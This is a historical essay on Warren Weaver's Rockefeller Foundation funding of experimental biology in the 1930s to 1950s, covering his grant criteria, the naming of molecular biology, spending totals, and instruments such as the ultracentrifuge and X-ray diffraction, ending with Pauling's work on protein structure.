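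Weaver's method had a clear advantage when he wanted to change a field that already had leaders, because a panel of senior biochemists would probably have chosen more of their peers. Only a few of the people he supported under biochemistry and biophysics were biochemists in the usual academic sense, and Kohler names three: Vincent du Vigneaud, Hans Clarke and Hans Krebs. The rest were mostly chemists, physicists, physiologists, mathematicians and other biologists. The older leaders of American biochemistry were conspicuously absent because Weaver thought outsiders were doing the most promising work.

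The disadvantage was that a scientist had no appeal against an officer's poor judgement. A panel can also be prejudiced, but each member's prejudice counts for less, and the members have usually done research like the work they are judging. Weaver admitted in his retrospect for the Rockefeller Foundation that he had never done biological work. He called this a "real handicap" and thought it made him too enthusiastic about research that yielded precise measurements.

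Kohler plainly prefers Weaver's way of making grants, and regrets that public funding has often lacked "a keen and discriminating vision". But he worked largely from the Foundation's files, which probably record the officers' reasoning in more detail than the experience of the scientists they passed over.

### Weaver's investment test

Weaver considered a field a good investment if it was promising and neither too needy nor already well funded. He assessed one field after another by this standard, mainly in a report of May 1936.

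Biochemistry did best. It had well-defined problems, good laboratories and a supply of recruits, but biochemists had hardly begun to use the new physical methods. Cell physiology also did well. Robert Chambers at New York University could operate on single living cells with fine glass needles, and Otto Warburg in Berlin was studying how cells use oxygen by measuring the light they absorb. In genetics, Weaver saw immediate opportunities in the chemistry of mutation and in how genes take effect. He treated the genetics of mammals as a separate, longer-term investment because it would need new institutions, equipment and staff before it produced much.

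Weaver limited support for other fields for different reasons. He thought experimental embryology was small but healthy and needed no special help. He expected biochemists and X-ray specialists to learn a lot from developing embryos eventually, but not for some time. Nutrition was important and growing fast, but government agencies and drug companies already supported it well, so within that field he funded only the biochemistry of vitamins. With biophysics, the Foundation would have had to build the discipline first. When Weaver advised a new foundation on what to fund in 1938, he recommended biophysics, in Kohler's paraphrase, to those with faith and patience.

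The test was both sensible and convenient. Kohler points out that applying new physical techniques to old problems in biochemistry was almost certain to yield results, often striking ones, which helped Weaver with the trustees. But the grants may have made less difference for the same reason, since a field with good laboratories, able recruits and a record of success might well have advanced without them. Weaver's best defence is that he looked for neglected work inside successful fields, such as the use of physical instruments, when few other funders would pay for it.

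Weaver made at least one important exception to his usual test. In 1936 he complained that the whole programme suffered from the weakness of American organic chemistry, whose leaders he could count on "less than the fingers of one hand". That weakness might have been a reason to stay away, as he did from biophysics. But biochemists needed organic chemists to work out the structure of natural substances, so he supported the subject, often in Europe, where it was much stronger. The Foundation's grants for 1939 included $115,000 for a new organic chemistry laboratory at Oxford. In effect, he was asking whether a gap in one field was holding up several others. The investment test doesn't include that question, which may be just as useful to a funder who wants to advance a whole area of science.

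### The split with Gregg in 1937

Before 1937 Weaver and Gregg settled borderline cases as they came up, such as whose division should pay for Einar Lundsgaard's work on the chemistry of muscle contraction and Henry Dale's on how nerves pass on their signals. The system worked because the two men got on well and both thought in terms of problems rather than disciplines. But suspicious trustees could easily criticize it, since two divisions were paying for work in the same eight fields.

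Fosdick transferred hormones, nutrition and sex research from Weaver's programme to Gregg. Weaver did not mind losing subjects that were no longer fashionable, but he did not want to lose any money. The Foundation had an unofficial policy of keeping the divisions roughly equal in size, and he argued that a programme that lost some subjects should expand into others. He asked to add organic and physical chemistry and to hire a new member of staff in biochemistry.

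The transfer was incomplete. In 1938 Weaver's division gave $58,800 to a laboratory in Zurich where Leopold Ruzicka was making sex hormones, and $61,200 to Heilbron's group in London for work on vitamins, sterols and sex hormones. The Foundation's report listed both grants under organic chemistry. It also still had a heading for nutrition, with a grant of $75,000 to the University of Illinois for research on amino acids. Weaver mainly gave up hormone and nutrition research close to medical use, and he kept much of the chemistry.

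### Naming molecular biology in 1938

The name "molecular biology" first appeared in the Foundation's report for 1938. In his section, Weaver described a relatively new field "which may be called molecular biology", where researchers used delicate new techniques to study ever smaller details of living processes. *Science Spawned by Foundations*, a page from the American science-policy centre CSPO, credits him with the first use of the term. Fosdick also used it in his president's review in the same volume, calling the field "a small but significant salient" in biology.

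The definition was about instruments and scale and did not mention genes or DNA. The eight grants under the heading paid for Chambers's glass needles, Astbury's X-rays, two projects at Washington University in St Louis on nerve, muscle and embryos, two on proteins and metabolism at Columbia and Cornell, and two on cyclotrons. Genetics had a separate heading. The funded work closest to the later meaning of "molecular biology" was probably at Rochester, where Curt Stern was feeding radioactive phosphorus to fruit flies to see whether it caused mutations. The report notes that chromosomes contain nucleic acid, which is rich in phosphorus, and that the acid's relation to the genes was "not clearly understood".

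The eight grants came to $310,900, or 11 per cent of the $2,829,870 that the division appropriated that year. Adding everything under organic and physical chemistry, including $70,000 for Caltech, raises the share to 23 per cent. The name therefore covered a fairly small part of the programme when Weaver introduced it.

The Rockefeller Archive Center reports that scientists quickly picked up the term "molecular biology". Weaver was slower to use it for the whole programme. In his 1958 accounts, he still called the programme experimental biology and listed molecular biology as one of eight branches within one part of it. Later writers who use the name for everything he funded make the programme look more unified than it was.

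### Counting projects

The 39 projects at the end of 1934 allow a rough measure of concentration by field. Weaver had 16 in biochemistry and biophysics (41 per cent), 10 in physiology and embryology (26 per cent), seven in endocrinology and nutrition (18 per cent) and six in genetics (15 per cent). The effective number of fields is the number of equally sized fields that would be just as concentrated. To find it, one squares each share, adds the squares and divides one by the total:

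1 ÷ (0.41² + 0.26² + 0.18² + 0.15²) ≈ 3.4

The result would be 4 if the projects were spread evenly across fields and 1 if they were all in one field, so 3.4 is close to an even spread. The projects were much more concentrated by country, with 31 of the 39 (79 per cent) in the United States.

The figure of 3.4 depends heavily on how the categories are drawn. Counting biochemistry and biophysics as two fields with eight projects each would raise the effective number to 4.9. The figure also doesn't reflect that Weaver, who spread his projects quite evenly within experimental biology, had nearly abandoned physics, astronomy and the earth sciences.

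Counting projects also ignores differences in grant size. In 1938, Chicago's endowment, together with $180,000 to support its biologists while the university raised its share, made up 59 per cent of the division's appropriations but only a tiny fraction of its projects.

### What the $90 million covers

Weaver wrote in his autobiography, as Rees quotes it, that his experimental biology programme made grants of "roughly ninety million dollars" between 1932 and 1959. This figure is far too high to be the cost of creating molecular biology. In the Foundation's report for 1958, Weaver gives the exact total as $88,348,093 and explains that he is using the programme's name for everything in the natural sciences. Agriculture, which the division took up in earnest only in the early 1940s, accounts for 32.4 per cent of the total, and a later programme of virus research for 5.5 per cent.

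| What the figure covers, 1932 to 1959 | Amount |
|---|---|
| The whole natural sciences programme, including agriculture and viruses | $88.3 million |
| Experimental biology alone | $48.9 million |
| The part of experimental biology that Weaver assigned to particular fields | $25.5 million |
| Molecular biology in the United States, by Lily Kay's estimate | About $25 million |

Experimental biology itself received $48.9 million. Weaver classed $23.4 million of this as basic support and did not divide it by field. Of the remaining $25.5 million, $11.1 million went to branches of biology such as genetics and physiology, about $10.7 million to biochemistry and related chemistry, $3.3 million to work between biology and physics, and $0.5 million to mathematics in biology.

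Kay's estimate is close to Weaver's $25.5 million, but the two figures probably count different grants. Kay estimated the cost of molecular biology in one country, while Weaver's sum covers all the named fields and includes Europe. Both could be roughly right. A defensible figure for the Foundation's spending on the new biology could be anywhere from $25 million to $49 million, depending on whether it includes general support for biology departments.

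Even $49 million may be slightly too low, because Weaver warned that some grants he had classed under agriculture and viruses paid for modern experimental biology. None of the totals matches the archive's dates for the programme, 1933 to 1951. All of them also add Depression dollars to 1950s dollars, when prices were about twice as high, so they understate how much of the real support came early.

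By Weaver's figures, research grants took 62.5 per cent of the $88.3 million, fellowships and other training 13.5 per cent, the division's own field work in agriculture and viruses 16.4 per cent, and endowments and buildings 7.6 per cent. Between 1929 and 1932, 67 per cent of the division's money had gone on capital. Weaver largely stopped paying for buildings and endowments, with exceptions such as Chicago and Johns Hopkins.

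### The share of each laboratory

No complete list of payments by laboratory is available, but the Foundation added up its grants to Caltech, the best-known centre of the programme. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Confidential Monthly Report* (1949), written for the trustees, puts them at $440,865 for chemistry and biology from 1932 until 1946, or about $31,000 a year. From 1938, much of this came under a single commitment of up to $300,000 over six years. Between 1946 and 1948 the Foundation promised another $800,000, bringing the total to $1,240,865.

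That is 2.5 per cent of the $48.9 million for experimental biology. Caltech's share over the whole period may have been higher, because its total stops in 1948, but it was clearly far below a quarter. Rose's International Education Board had given Caltech $6 million for one telescope.

The Foundation paid for only part of what Caltech's biologists and chemists did. In 1946 they drew up a joint plan that would cost $400,000 a year for fifteen years. The Foundation's main grant towards it was $100,000 a year for seven years, a quarter of the planned yearly budget. The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, a polio charity, gave $60,000 a year.

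The biggest single grants went elsewhere. *1940 Rockefeller Foundation* (2013), another reposted summary, lists $1,150,000 to the University of California for a giant cyclotron. The next largest natural-science grant it lists is $200,000 to MIT for biological engineering. The cyclotron grant was more than two and a half times what the Foundation had given Caltech's chemists and biologists up to 1946. In 1935 the Foundation gave $1 million to the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution to complete a commitment made before Weaver's time. Ranking institutions by dollars would put Chicago, California and Woods Hole near the top, but would show little about where Weaver hoped the new biology would come from.

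The programme was most concentrated in who made its decisions. Weaver counted 36 officers who had worked on the science programme at some point over 27 years, but he was responsible for it throughout, and only four people ran the division in 1938. The range of fields was narrow compared with the whole of science but fairly broad within biology. Apart from a few very large gifts, the programme was less concentrated by institution than Rose's had been. A small group with similar views was making many medium-sized grants to different laboratories. The programme lost little if one laboratory failed, but a mistake in the officers' shared view of biology could have affected nearly every grant.

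## The instruments the grants paid for

Kohler credits Weaver with much of the support for using isotopes, ultracentrifuges and X-ray crystallography in biology in the 1930s. In his retrospect for the Rockefeller Foundation, Weaver divided the methods into new ways of separating the substances in living matter and new ways of seeing them. He used "seeing" to mean any procedure that let the experimenter draw a structure, however indirectly. Biologists needed both kinds of method because a cell is a mixture of many substances and a light microscope can't show details finer than about a ten-thousandth of a centimetre.

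Hardly any of these methods began with the programme. Physicists and chemists had invented most of them earlier for their own purposes, and the Foundation paid to copy the instruments, improve them and apply them to biology. Later, companies and governments made the equipment common.

### The ultracentrifuge

A centrifuge separates a mixture by spinning it, as a dairy does to get cream from milk. Protein molecules are so small that the jostling of the water around them keeps them evenly spread, so moving them takes an enormous force. The Svedberg ("The" was short for Theodor), a chemist at Uppsala in Sweden, built the first ultracentrifuge strong enough to do it. According to AUC University's *History of AUC Instrumentation*, he built it in 1924 to measure gold particles and turned to proteins afterwards.

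The Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report 1936* (1936) describes a later model. Oil-driven turbines turned the rotor 60,000 times a minute and produced a force 350,000 times that of gravity. The machine took nearly an hour to reach full speed and just as long to stop. The solution spun in a small cell with windows while a beam of light shone through it. As the protein moved outwards, it left clear liquid behind, and a camera photographed the moving boundary at regular intervals.

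From the photographs, a chemist could work out the weight of the molecule. The outward force on a molecule of mass m, at distance r from the axis and turning at angular speed ω, is m(1 − vρ)ω²r. The bracket allows for buoyancy, since the molecule pushes some liquid aside. The molecule quickly reaches a steady speed u, at which the drag of the liquid, fu, equals that force. Dividing the speed by the acceleration ω²r gives the sedimentation coefficient:

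s = u/ω²r = m(1 − vρ)/f

The difficulty is f, the friction, which depends on the molecule's unknown size and shape. But the same friction also slows the molecule's random spreading, or diffusion. Einstein had shown that the diffusion coefficient D equals kT/f, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature. Dividing s by D makes f disappear. Multiplying by the number of molecules in a mole then turns m into the molar mass M, and k into the gas constant R. The result is the Svedberg equation:

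M = sRT / D(1 − vρ)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for haemoglobin in water at 20 °C |
|---|---|---|
| s | Sedimentation coefficient | 4.5 × 10^-13 s |
| R | Gas constant | 8.314 J per mole per kelvin |
| T | Absolute temperature | 293 K |
| D | Diffusion coefficient | 6.9 × 10^-11 m²/s |
| v | Volume that one gram of the protein takes up in solution | 0.749 cm³/g |
| ρ | Density of the liquid | 0.998 g/cm³ |

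For haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, sRT is 1.096 × 10^-9. The bracket is 1 − 0.7475, or 0.2525, and multiplying it by D gives 1.742 × 10^-11. Dividing sRT by this product gives 62.9 kilograms per mole, or about 63,000 grams per mole. One molecule of haemoglobin therefore weighs about as much as 63,000 hydrogen atoms.

Svedberg needed so much force because, by the same numbers, haemoglobin would take about seven years to sink a millimetre under ordinary gravity, even without diffusion to counteract the sinking. At 350,000 times gravity, it moves more than five millimetres in an hour.

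AUC University gives Svedberg's early figure as 68,000. He got it by spinning the solution until settling and diffusion balanced, and his first measurement from the speed of settling agreed with it. The modern value is about 64,500. Differences of this size are unsurprising, because the bracketed term is a small difference between two similar numbers, so an error of 1 per cent in v changes the answer by about 3 per cent.

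Weaver knew the theory of the ultracentrifuge better than most. In 1924 he and Mason had published a paper on particles that settle and diffuse at the same time, and Rees reports that it turned out to contain the machine's fundamental theory. Svedberg was working at Wisconsin, their university, when he planned the ultracentrifuge. Weaver and Mason therefore had a personal connection with an instrument the Foundation later paid for. They could probably judge it well, but they may also have been too fond of it.

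Before Svedberg's work, many chemists thought that proteins were loose clumps of small molecules with no fixed size. In an ultracentrifuge, a solution of such clumps would have formed a blurred boundary, since clumps of different sizes settle at different speeds. Svedberg found that haemoglobin moved as one sharp boundary, as expected if every molecule weighs the same. Uppsala University's *The (Theodor) Svedberg* credits his discovery that proteins are very large molecules with giving biochemistry a completely new starting point. Svedberg won his Nobel Prize in 1926, seven years before Weaver's programme began, so the programme did not produce the most important idea to come from the ultracentrifuge.

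Later work was closer to medicine. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report 1937* (1937) describes how researchers used ultracentrifuges to count the kinds of protein in blood and found that the proteins' sizes and shapes changed in certain diseases. They also concentrated the yellow fever virus, a virus that causes growths in rabbits, and several that cause mosaic diseases in plants. Concentrating viruses was useful because a virus is little more than protein and nucleic acid and is much simpler to study than a cell.

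But the machine gave only a molecule's weight and some idea of its shape, and even the weight could be misleading. Weaver recalled that chemists had first put insulin's weight at 36,000. They had actually been weighing groups of twelve chains. Depending on the conditions, the measured weight could be 6,000, 12,000 or 36,000.

The Foundation's best-documented purchase was a $27,500 Svedberg machine for the University of Wisconsin in 1936. It chose Wisconsin because two scientists there had trained extensively in Svedberg's laboratory. The Foundation had also helped install a Svedberg machine at the Lister Institute in London.

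Foundation documents differ on how rare the machines were. Weaver wrote in 1958 that only two existed in 1936, at Uppsala and the Lister Institute, and the Rockefeller Foundation's *The Foundation supports work leading to the development of two pioneering devices* accordingly calls Wisconsin's the third in the world and the first in America. But the Foundation's report for 1936 mentions another in commercial use in the United States. That report is more likely to be right because it was written at the time. If so, Wisconsin's was the first at an American university and at least the fourth overall.

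The Foundation also paid for work on a simpler design, which probably did more to spread the technique. Jesse Beams and Edward Pickels at the University of Virginia had worked out the principles of an air-driven rotor. Pickels and Johannes Bauer developed it in the Foundation's International Health Division laboratories at the Rockefeller Institute. In 1937 Weaver's division gave Virginia $8,000 for an electric version, less than a third of the price of Wisconsin's machine.

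Svedberg's machines were huge and needed their own rooms and power supplies, according to the Beckman Foundation's *Ultracentrifuge*. Pickels spun the rotor in a vacuum, which cut friction and allowed a much smaller machine, and he founded a company, Spinco, to sell it. IRB, a Swiss research institute, displays a Spinco centrifuge built in 1955 with serial number 554. If Spinco numbered that model from one, it had sold hundreds. Creeth (2010), in *From Oil-Turbine to Model E*, recalls that Spinco's electric Model E, made for measuring molecules, was widely available by the 1960s, especially in the United States. While writing his retrospect in 1958, Weaver heard that Wisconsin had stopped using its oil-driven machine.

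### X-rays and protein fibres

Unlike an ultracentrifuge, X-ray diffraction can show how the atoms in a molecule are arranged. Each atom in the path of an X-ray beam scatters a little of it. If the atoms form a regular pattern, the scattered waves cancel in most directions and reinforce each other in a few, where they leave spots on a film. Max von Laue discovered the effect in 1912, and William and Lawrence Bragg soon used it to find the structures of simple crystals such as salt.

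The Braggs treated a crystal as a stack of layers a distance d apart. A wave that reflects from the second layer travels further than one that reflects from the first, by 2d sin θ, where θ is the angle between the beam and the layers. The two waves reinforce each other only if the extra distance is a whole number n of wavelengths λ. This is Bragg's law:

nλ = 2d sin θ

William Astbury applied the method to wool in the Textile Physics Laboratory at the University of Leeds. Wool consists largely of keratin, a protein also found in hair and nails. On Astbury's films, one of the strongest marks from unstretched wool corresponded to a pattern repeating every 5.1 ångströms along the fibre (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). With X-rays from a copper target, which have a wavelength of 1.54 ångströms, and n = 1:

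sin θ = 1.54 / (2 × 5.1) = 0.151, so θ = 8.7°

The beam bends through twice this angle, 17.4°, so the mark appears about 12.5 millimetres from the centre of a film placed 40 millimetres behind the fibre. Astbury worked in reverse, measuring the mark's position on the film and calculating the spacing from it.

When Astbury stretched wet wool, the mark disappeared and another appeared further out, at what would be about 20 millimetres from the centre of the same film. The new mark corresponded to a spacing of about 3.3 ångströms, roughly the length of one amino acid in a straightened chain. Astbury concluded that the chains in ordinary wool are folded and that stretching pulls them straight, which would explain why wool is elastic. The Rockefeller Foundation's report for 1938 compares the folded chain to an accordion. He then extended many of these results to myosin, a protein in muscle. This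 suggested that very different tissues might depend on the same kind of molecular folding, the sort of unity that Weaver hoped to find.

The pictures did not show how the chain folded. The molecules in a fibre line up lengthwise but face every way around its axis, so the film shows a few smeared arcs instead of the hundreds of sharp spots that a good crystal gives. Many different folds repeat every 5.1 ångströms, so Astbury could not identify the right one from that spacing alone. He was right that the chains fold and straighten, but wrong about the shape of the fold, which Pauling later found to be a helix.

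Better crystals would have removed only some of the uncertainty. A film records the strength of each scattered wave but not how its peaks line up with those of the other waves, and calculating the structure directly requires both. Weaver explained that the scientist had to guess an arrangement of atoms, calculate the pattern it would produce, and compare that with the film. This could take months or years, even with chemists ruling out unlikely guesses.

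Astbury had built his own powerful X-ray tube and found his subject through the wool industry before Weaver gave him any money. The Foundation's grants let him extend his X-ray work from textiles to biology. At Washington University in St Louis, Francis Schmitt used part of a $50,000 grant to study nerves with a similar method. He and his colleagues found that the white sheath around a nerve fibre is a stack of alternating layers of protein and fatty material. A blurry picture was good enough because they wanted to know the order and thickness of the layers, not the position of every atom. They also found a way to take X-ray pictures of a nerve while it was carrying a signal.

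In 1937 the Foundation funded a more ambitious attempt to study the gene directly, paying $5,000 for a year's work at the Carnegie Institution of Washington on preparing chromosomes for X-rays. One of Astbury's staff and an American colleague were to pull the tiny threads out of individual cells and lay them side by side in a bundle. The Foundation predicted an advance of great importance to genetics if they succeeded. Biologists eventually got the structure of DNA from X-ray pictures of purified DNA drawn into fibres, a much easier method than dissecting chromosomes. The idea of X-raying the genetic material was sound, but in 1937 nobody knew which part of the chromosome to purify.

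### Isotope tracers

Atoms of the same element can differ in weight. These different forms are called isotopes, and some are radioactive. A living cell treats the isotopes of most elements almost identically, so a biochemist can build a rare isotope into a food, feed it to an animal, and then look for the isotope in the animal's tissues.

Suppose an adult rat eats 100 milligrams of nitrogen a day in protein, excretes 100 milligrams, and stays the same weight. It may be burning the food as fuel and leaving its tissues alone, apart from small repairs. Or it may be building the new protein into its tissues while breaking down an equal amount of old protein. Weighing what goes in and out can't distinguish between these explanations, but labeling the nitrogen in the food can. Most of the label will soon turn up in the urine if the rat is burning the food, whereas much of it will stay in the body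 if the rat is building the protein into its tissues.

The Hungarian chemist Georg von Hevesy began using radioactive lead as a tracer in 1913, and in 1923 he followed it through bean plants. The method had limited use in biology because most of the radioactive isotopes then available were of heavy metals that play little part in living things. Two discoveries changed that, and neither depended on Weaver's programme. At Columbia University in 1931, Harold Urey discovered heavy hydrogen, which weighs twice as much as ordinary hydrogen and combines with oxygen to make heavy water. In 1934, Irène and Frédéric Joliot-Curie learned to make ordinary elements radioactive.

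In Copenhagen, Hevesy and his colleagues drank heavy water to measure how long water stays in the human body, and he fed radioactive phosphorus to rats. Some of the phosphorus entered the rats' bones and later left them, which showed that even the skeleton exchanges its atoms. Bohr supplied the laboratory and the physics, while Krogh, the partnership's physiologist, used heavy water to study how water passes through living membranes. The Foundation's joint grant of 1935 helped turn these first trials into a research programme.

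Hevesy made his first radioactive phosphorus with a radium source, but radium could not supply enough labelled atoms for many laboratories, so the Foundation began to pay for larger machines. In 1937 it gave $12,500 towards a cyclotron in Copenhagen, $36,000 to the University of Minnesota for a high-voltage generator and research with it, and $18,000 to two laboratories in Paris. The next year it gave $30,000 towards a cyclotron for biology and medicine at Berkeley, as well as the grant for running Rochester's machine at night. At Rochester, George Whipple used radioactive iron to follow the metal from the gut to the liver, the bone marrow and finally the red blood cells.

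Research on proteins needed heavy nitrogen, which doesn't decay, because half of the available radioactive nitrogen decays in about ten minutes, far too fast for a feeding experiment. Heavy nitrogen is harder to detect, so researchers used a mass spectrometer, which gives atoms an electric charge and sends them through a magnetic field that bends the paths of light atoms more than heavy ones.

Columbia had an unusual advantage because Urey was concentrating heavy isotopes there and Hans Clarke, who ran the biochemistry department, had taken in Rudolf Schoenheimer, a biochemist who had left Nazi Germany. Schoenheimer and David Rittenberg, who had trained with Urey, first fed mice fats containing heavy hydrogen. The mice stored much of the labelled fat before burning any, even when they were eating too little to maintain their weight, so fat stores were evidently more than an emergency reserve.

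They then gave adult rats amino acids that contained heavy nitrogen. The rats weren't growing, so most biochemists would have expected them to excrete nearly all of it. In one experiment, with the amino acid leucine, more than half of the heavy nitrogen ended up in the rats' proteins. Schoenheimer concluded that the body constantly breaks down and rebuilds its proteins and fats, and he called this a dynamic state. This work probably did more to change how biologists thought about living matter than anything else the Foundation's instrument grants helped to pay for in the 1930s. In 1938 the Foundation gave the Columbia group $71,500 for another five years.

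A tracer shows only where the labelled atom went, and it is easy to infer too much from that. At Cornell, Vincent du Vigneaud fed animals methionine, a sulphur-containing amino acid, labelled with heavy hydrogen in known positions. He found heavy hydrogen in another sulphur compound, cystine, and the Rockefeller Foundation reported in 1938 that the body turns methionine into cystine in a single reaction. Du Vigneaud's group later overturned this by labelling methionine's sulphur and carbon separately and finding that only the sulphur reached the cystine. The body takes cystine's carbon from a different amino acid.

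### Electrophoresis and spectroscopy

Two proteins of the same weight look alike in an ultracentrifuge, but they may carry different electric charges. Electrophoresis separates them by putting the solution in an electric field, where particles with more charge for their size move faster. The principle dates from 1809, and Arne Tiselius, Svedberg's former assistant, made it precise enough for proteins in the mid-1930s. He cooled the solution to keep currents from stirring it and used an optical system that turned each moving boundary into a peak on a photograph. The Foundation had supported him before his machine was famous, with a fellowship at Princeton from 1934 to 1935.

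With his electrophoresis apparatus, Tiselius separated blood serum into albumin and three groups of globulins, which he called alpha, beta and gamma. He and Elvin Kabat, an American who came to Uppsala on another Rockefeller fellowship, found that most antibodies were gamma globulins. In 1949 Pauling's group at Caltech ran haemoglobin from patients with sickle-cell anaemia through the same kind of apparatus and found that it moved differently from normal haemoglobin. An ultracentrifuge would not have detected the difference that causes the disease, because the two kinds of haemoglobin weigh almost exactly the same.

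A spectroscope measures which wavelengths of light a substance absorbs. A biochemist who knows a compound's absorption pattern can identify it, and can also measure how much is there, because the amount of light absorbed rises in proportion to the compound's concentration and the length of the light's path through it. The method does little damage, so it suits molecules that change as they function, such as haemoglobin, which changes colour as it takes up oxygen.

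Physicists and astronomers had relied on spectroscopes for decades, and the Foundation paid to adapt the instruments for biology. It gave $42,800 over four years to Thorfin Hogness and Fred Koch at the University of Chicago, who studied haemoglobin, hormones and vitamin A. In the Netherlands, the physicist Leonard Ornstein and the microbiologist Albert Kluyver received $59,850 for laboratory space, staff and equipment at Utrecht. They measured the light that some bacteria give off as they use oxygen, and the chemical work that other bacteria do in light. Ian Heilbron used the same general method to find a new form of vitamin A in the liver oil of freshwater fish.

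The work closest to later molecular biology was in Stockholm, where Torbjörn Caspersson combined a spectroscope with an ultraviolet microscope. Nucleic acids absorb ultraviolet light strongly, so he could estimate how much nucleic acid was in one part of a single cell. He found that cells making a lot of protein also contained a lot of RNA. This was an early sign that nucleic acids were involved in making proteins, though others didn't work out why until the 1950s.

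As with the ultracentrifuge, a company made the technique routine. In 1941 Arnold Beckman's firm in California began selling the DU spectrophotometer for $723. The price was about a tenth of a typical annual project grant, and biochemists no longer had to spend years building such an instrument, as the Chicago and Utrecht groups had.

### Were the instruments too expensive for a small funder?

The grants show that some equipment did have a threshold cost, at least for a while.

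| Technique | What the Foundation paid | How rare the equipment was | When it became common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultracentrifuge | $27,500 for Wisconsin's machine | Two known machines outside Uppsala in 1936 | The late 1950s |
| Radioactive tracers | $12,500 to $36,000 at each of five centres, 1937 to 1938 | A few centres had cyclotrons or generators | After the war, when the government supplied isotopes |
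| Heavy-isotope tracers | $71,500 over five years at Columbia | Probably fewer than a dozen mass spectrometers in 1940 | Many hundreds of spectrometers by 1958 |
| X-ray fibre work | $51,000 over five years at Leeds | A few specialist laboratories | Interpreting the pictures stayed expert work |
| Spectroscopy | $42,800 over four years at Chicago | Scientists built or adapted their own | From 1941, with the DU |

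The ultracentrifuge is the clearest case because a typical project grant could not have bought one. Wisconsin's cost about four times what such a grant provided in a year. The other figures are weaker evidence because they include salaries and supplies, which a funder can provide in smaller amounts.

An ultracentrifuge cost only about 1 per cent of what Weaver's division appropriated in 1938. A funder a tenth the size could have bought one every year and had most of its money left. The price of equipment is a good argument against very small grants, and perhaps for putting machines in only a few places, but it doesn't show that biology needed a funder as large as the Rockefeller Foundation, let alone one that dominated the field.

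Laboratories could also share instruments, as they did at Rochester. One ultracentrifuge could serve chemists, doctors and people studying wood, so it mattered more whether a university or city had one than whether each scientist did.

Skill may have been harder to supply than money. According to Rheinberger, each instrument at first existed in only a few privileged places, where one team often held nearly all the knowledge of how to run it. Scientists travelled to the instruments, to Uppsala for ultracentrifuges or to Stockholm for ultraviolet spectroscopy. He dates the change to the late 1950s, when people could use the machines without understanding how they worked inside. Before then, a grant for equipment was of little use without someone who had trained in the right laboratory. Weaver's division paid for fellowships as well as machines, and the fellowships therefore deserve part of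 the credit that accounts of the programme tend to give to the machines.

Some of the most useful techniques were inexpensive. In 1944 British chemists working for the wool industry's research association in Leeds perfected paper chromatography, which used paper and solvents that cost very little. They put a drop of a mixture on a sheet of filter paper and let a solvent creep along it, carrying some substances further than others. Turning the sheet and using a second solvent spread the substances into a pattern of spots. Weaver called chromatography one of the most dramatic successes of the period. Frederick Sanger used it to work out the order of the amino acids in insulin, and Chargaff used it, with ultraviolet spectroscopy, to measure the bases in DNA.

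It was also hard to predict how long an instrument would stay expensive. In the early 1940s the Foundation paid for electron microscopes, which show details far too small for light microscopes. It set up laboratories to serve whole universities because it assumed such an expensive tool was unlikely to come into general use. By 1958 single departments often had two or more, and Weaver admitted that the grants seemed "curious, in retrospect". He also described the grants for isotope machines as a temporary phase. The Atomic Energy Commission, the US government's nuclear energy agency, had become the main supplier of isotopes, so biologists no longer needed a cyclotron nearby.

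## The laboratories and scientists backed, with the failures and refusals

In a progress report of May 1936, Weaver admitted that a considerable part of his money had only "added to the quantity of research". According to Kohler, he then named the scientists whose work he thought the programme had redirected: Pauling at Caltech, Thorfin Hogness at Chicago, the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch, the organic chemist Robert Robinson, William Astbury at Leeds, the Swedish embryologist John Runnström, and Bohr, Krogh and Hevesy in Copenhagen.

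The list is useful because Weaver drew it up before anyone knew how the work would turn out. Pauling, Astbury and the Copenhagen group still look like good choices. Wrinch's theory of proteins was wrong, and most chemists had rejected it by about 1940. Later accounts are less balanced. The Rockefeller Archive Center lists the work of Pauling, George Beadle, Edward Tatum, Boris Ephrussi, Alfred Kühn and Otto Warburg among the major efforts the Foundation supported, but it names nobody whose work failed.

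### Pauling's move into proteins

Pauling had made his name with the structures of minerals and the quantum theory of the chemical bond. He spent his first Foundation grants mainly on fairly simple molecules. When his support came up for renewal, Weaver (1934) told him in *Letter from Warren Weaver to Linus Pauling* to expect $10,000 for one year to support work on problems of biological significance.

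Pauling asked for three years of funding to study haemoglobin and chlorophyll. He hoped to learn in that time how haemoglobin's iron-containing part joins the protein and takes up oxygen, and he warned Weaver that one year was unlikely to really test his methods. The Foundation agreed to three years, and Caltech added money for the basic structural chemistry that Pauling did not want to give up.

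| Period | Foundation support | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1932 to 1935 | $10,000 a year | Methods for finding molecular structures |
| 1935 to 1938 | $10,000 a year, with $5,000 a year from Caltech | Haemoglobin and related substances |
| From 1938 | Up to $300,000 over six years | Caltech's chemists and biologists together |
| Promised 1946 to 1948 | $800,000 | The same, on a larger scale |

The money clearly affected the direction of Pauling's work. *New website details Linus Pauling's breakthroughs in protein structure* (2013) attributes his move into biology to a lack of funding during the Depression, and credits the Foundation with paying for most of the new research. Weaver's letter can't have given him the idea of studying haemoglobin, because Pauling had dated his application a day earlier. But he had held Foundation money for over two years by then and must have known what Weaver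 wanted. He showed the kind of zeal Fosdick had expected of grant-seekers, and it suited him.

In January 1935, before the new grant started, Pauling wrote to Weaver that he had begun experiments on haemoglobin but could not easily find pure substances (*Letter from Linus Pauling to Warren Weaver*, 1935). His first important result came in 1936, when he and Charles Coryell found that a magnet attracts haemoglobin without oxygen and repels haemoglobin carrying it. Magnets attract molecules with unpaired electrons and weakly repel those whose electrons are all paired. Both the iron and the free oxygen molecule have unpaired electrons, so the electrons must rearrange when the two meet, which means that oxygen forms a true chemical bond with the iron.

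That year Pauling and Alfred Mirsky, a visitor from the Rockefeller Institute, also proposed that a protein is a chain folded in one particular way, with weak hydrogen bonds holding the fold in place. Heat breaks these bonds but leaves the chain whole, which is roughly what happens when an egg boils.

The fold took much longer to find. In 1937 Pauling tried to fold a chain so that it would repeat every 5.1 ångströms, as Astbury's X-ray pictures of wool seemed to require, but he failed. He thought he might have the dimensions of the amino acids wrong, so Robert Corey and others at Caltech spent about ten years measuring amino acids and short chains of them. Their measurements supported Pauling's view that the link between neighbouring amino acids is flat and rigid, which rules out most folds.

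In 1948, ill in bed in Oxford, Pauling drew a chain on paper and folded it while keeping the links flat. He got a helix, later called the alpha helix, in which each amino acid rises 1.5 ångströms and 3.6 of them make one turn:

3.6 × 1.5 = 5.4 ångströms per turn

Astbury's figure was 5.1, so Pauling delayed publication for about two years. He and his colleagues then published seven papers on protein structure in the spring of 1951.

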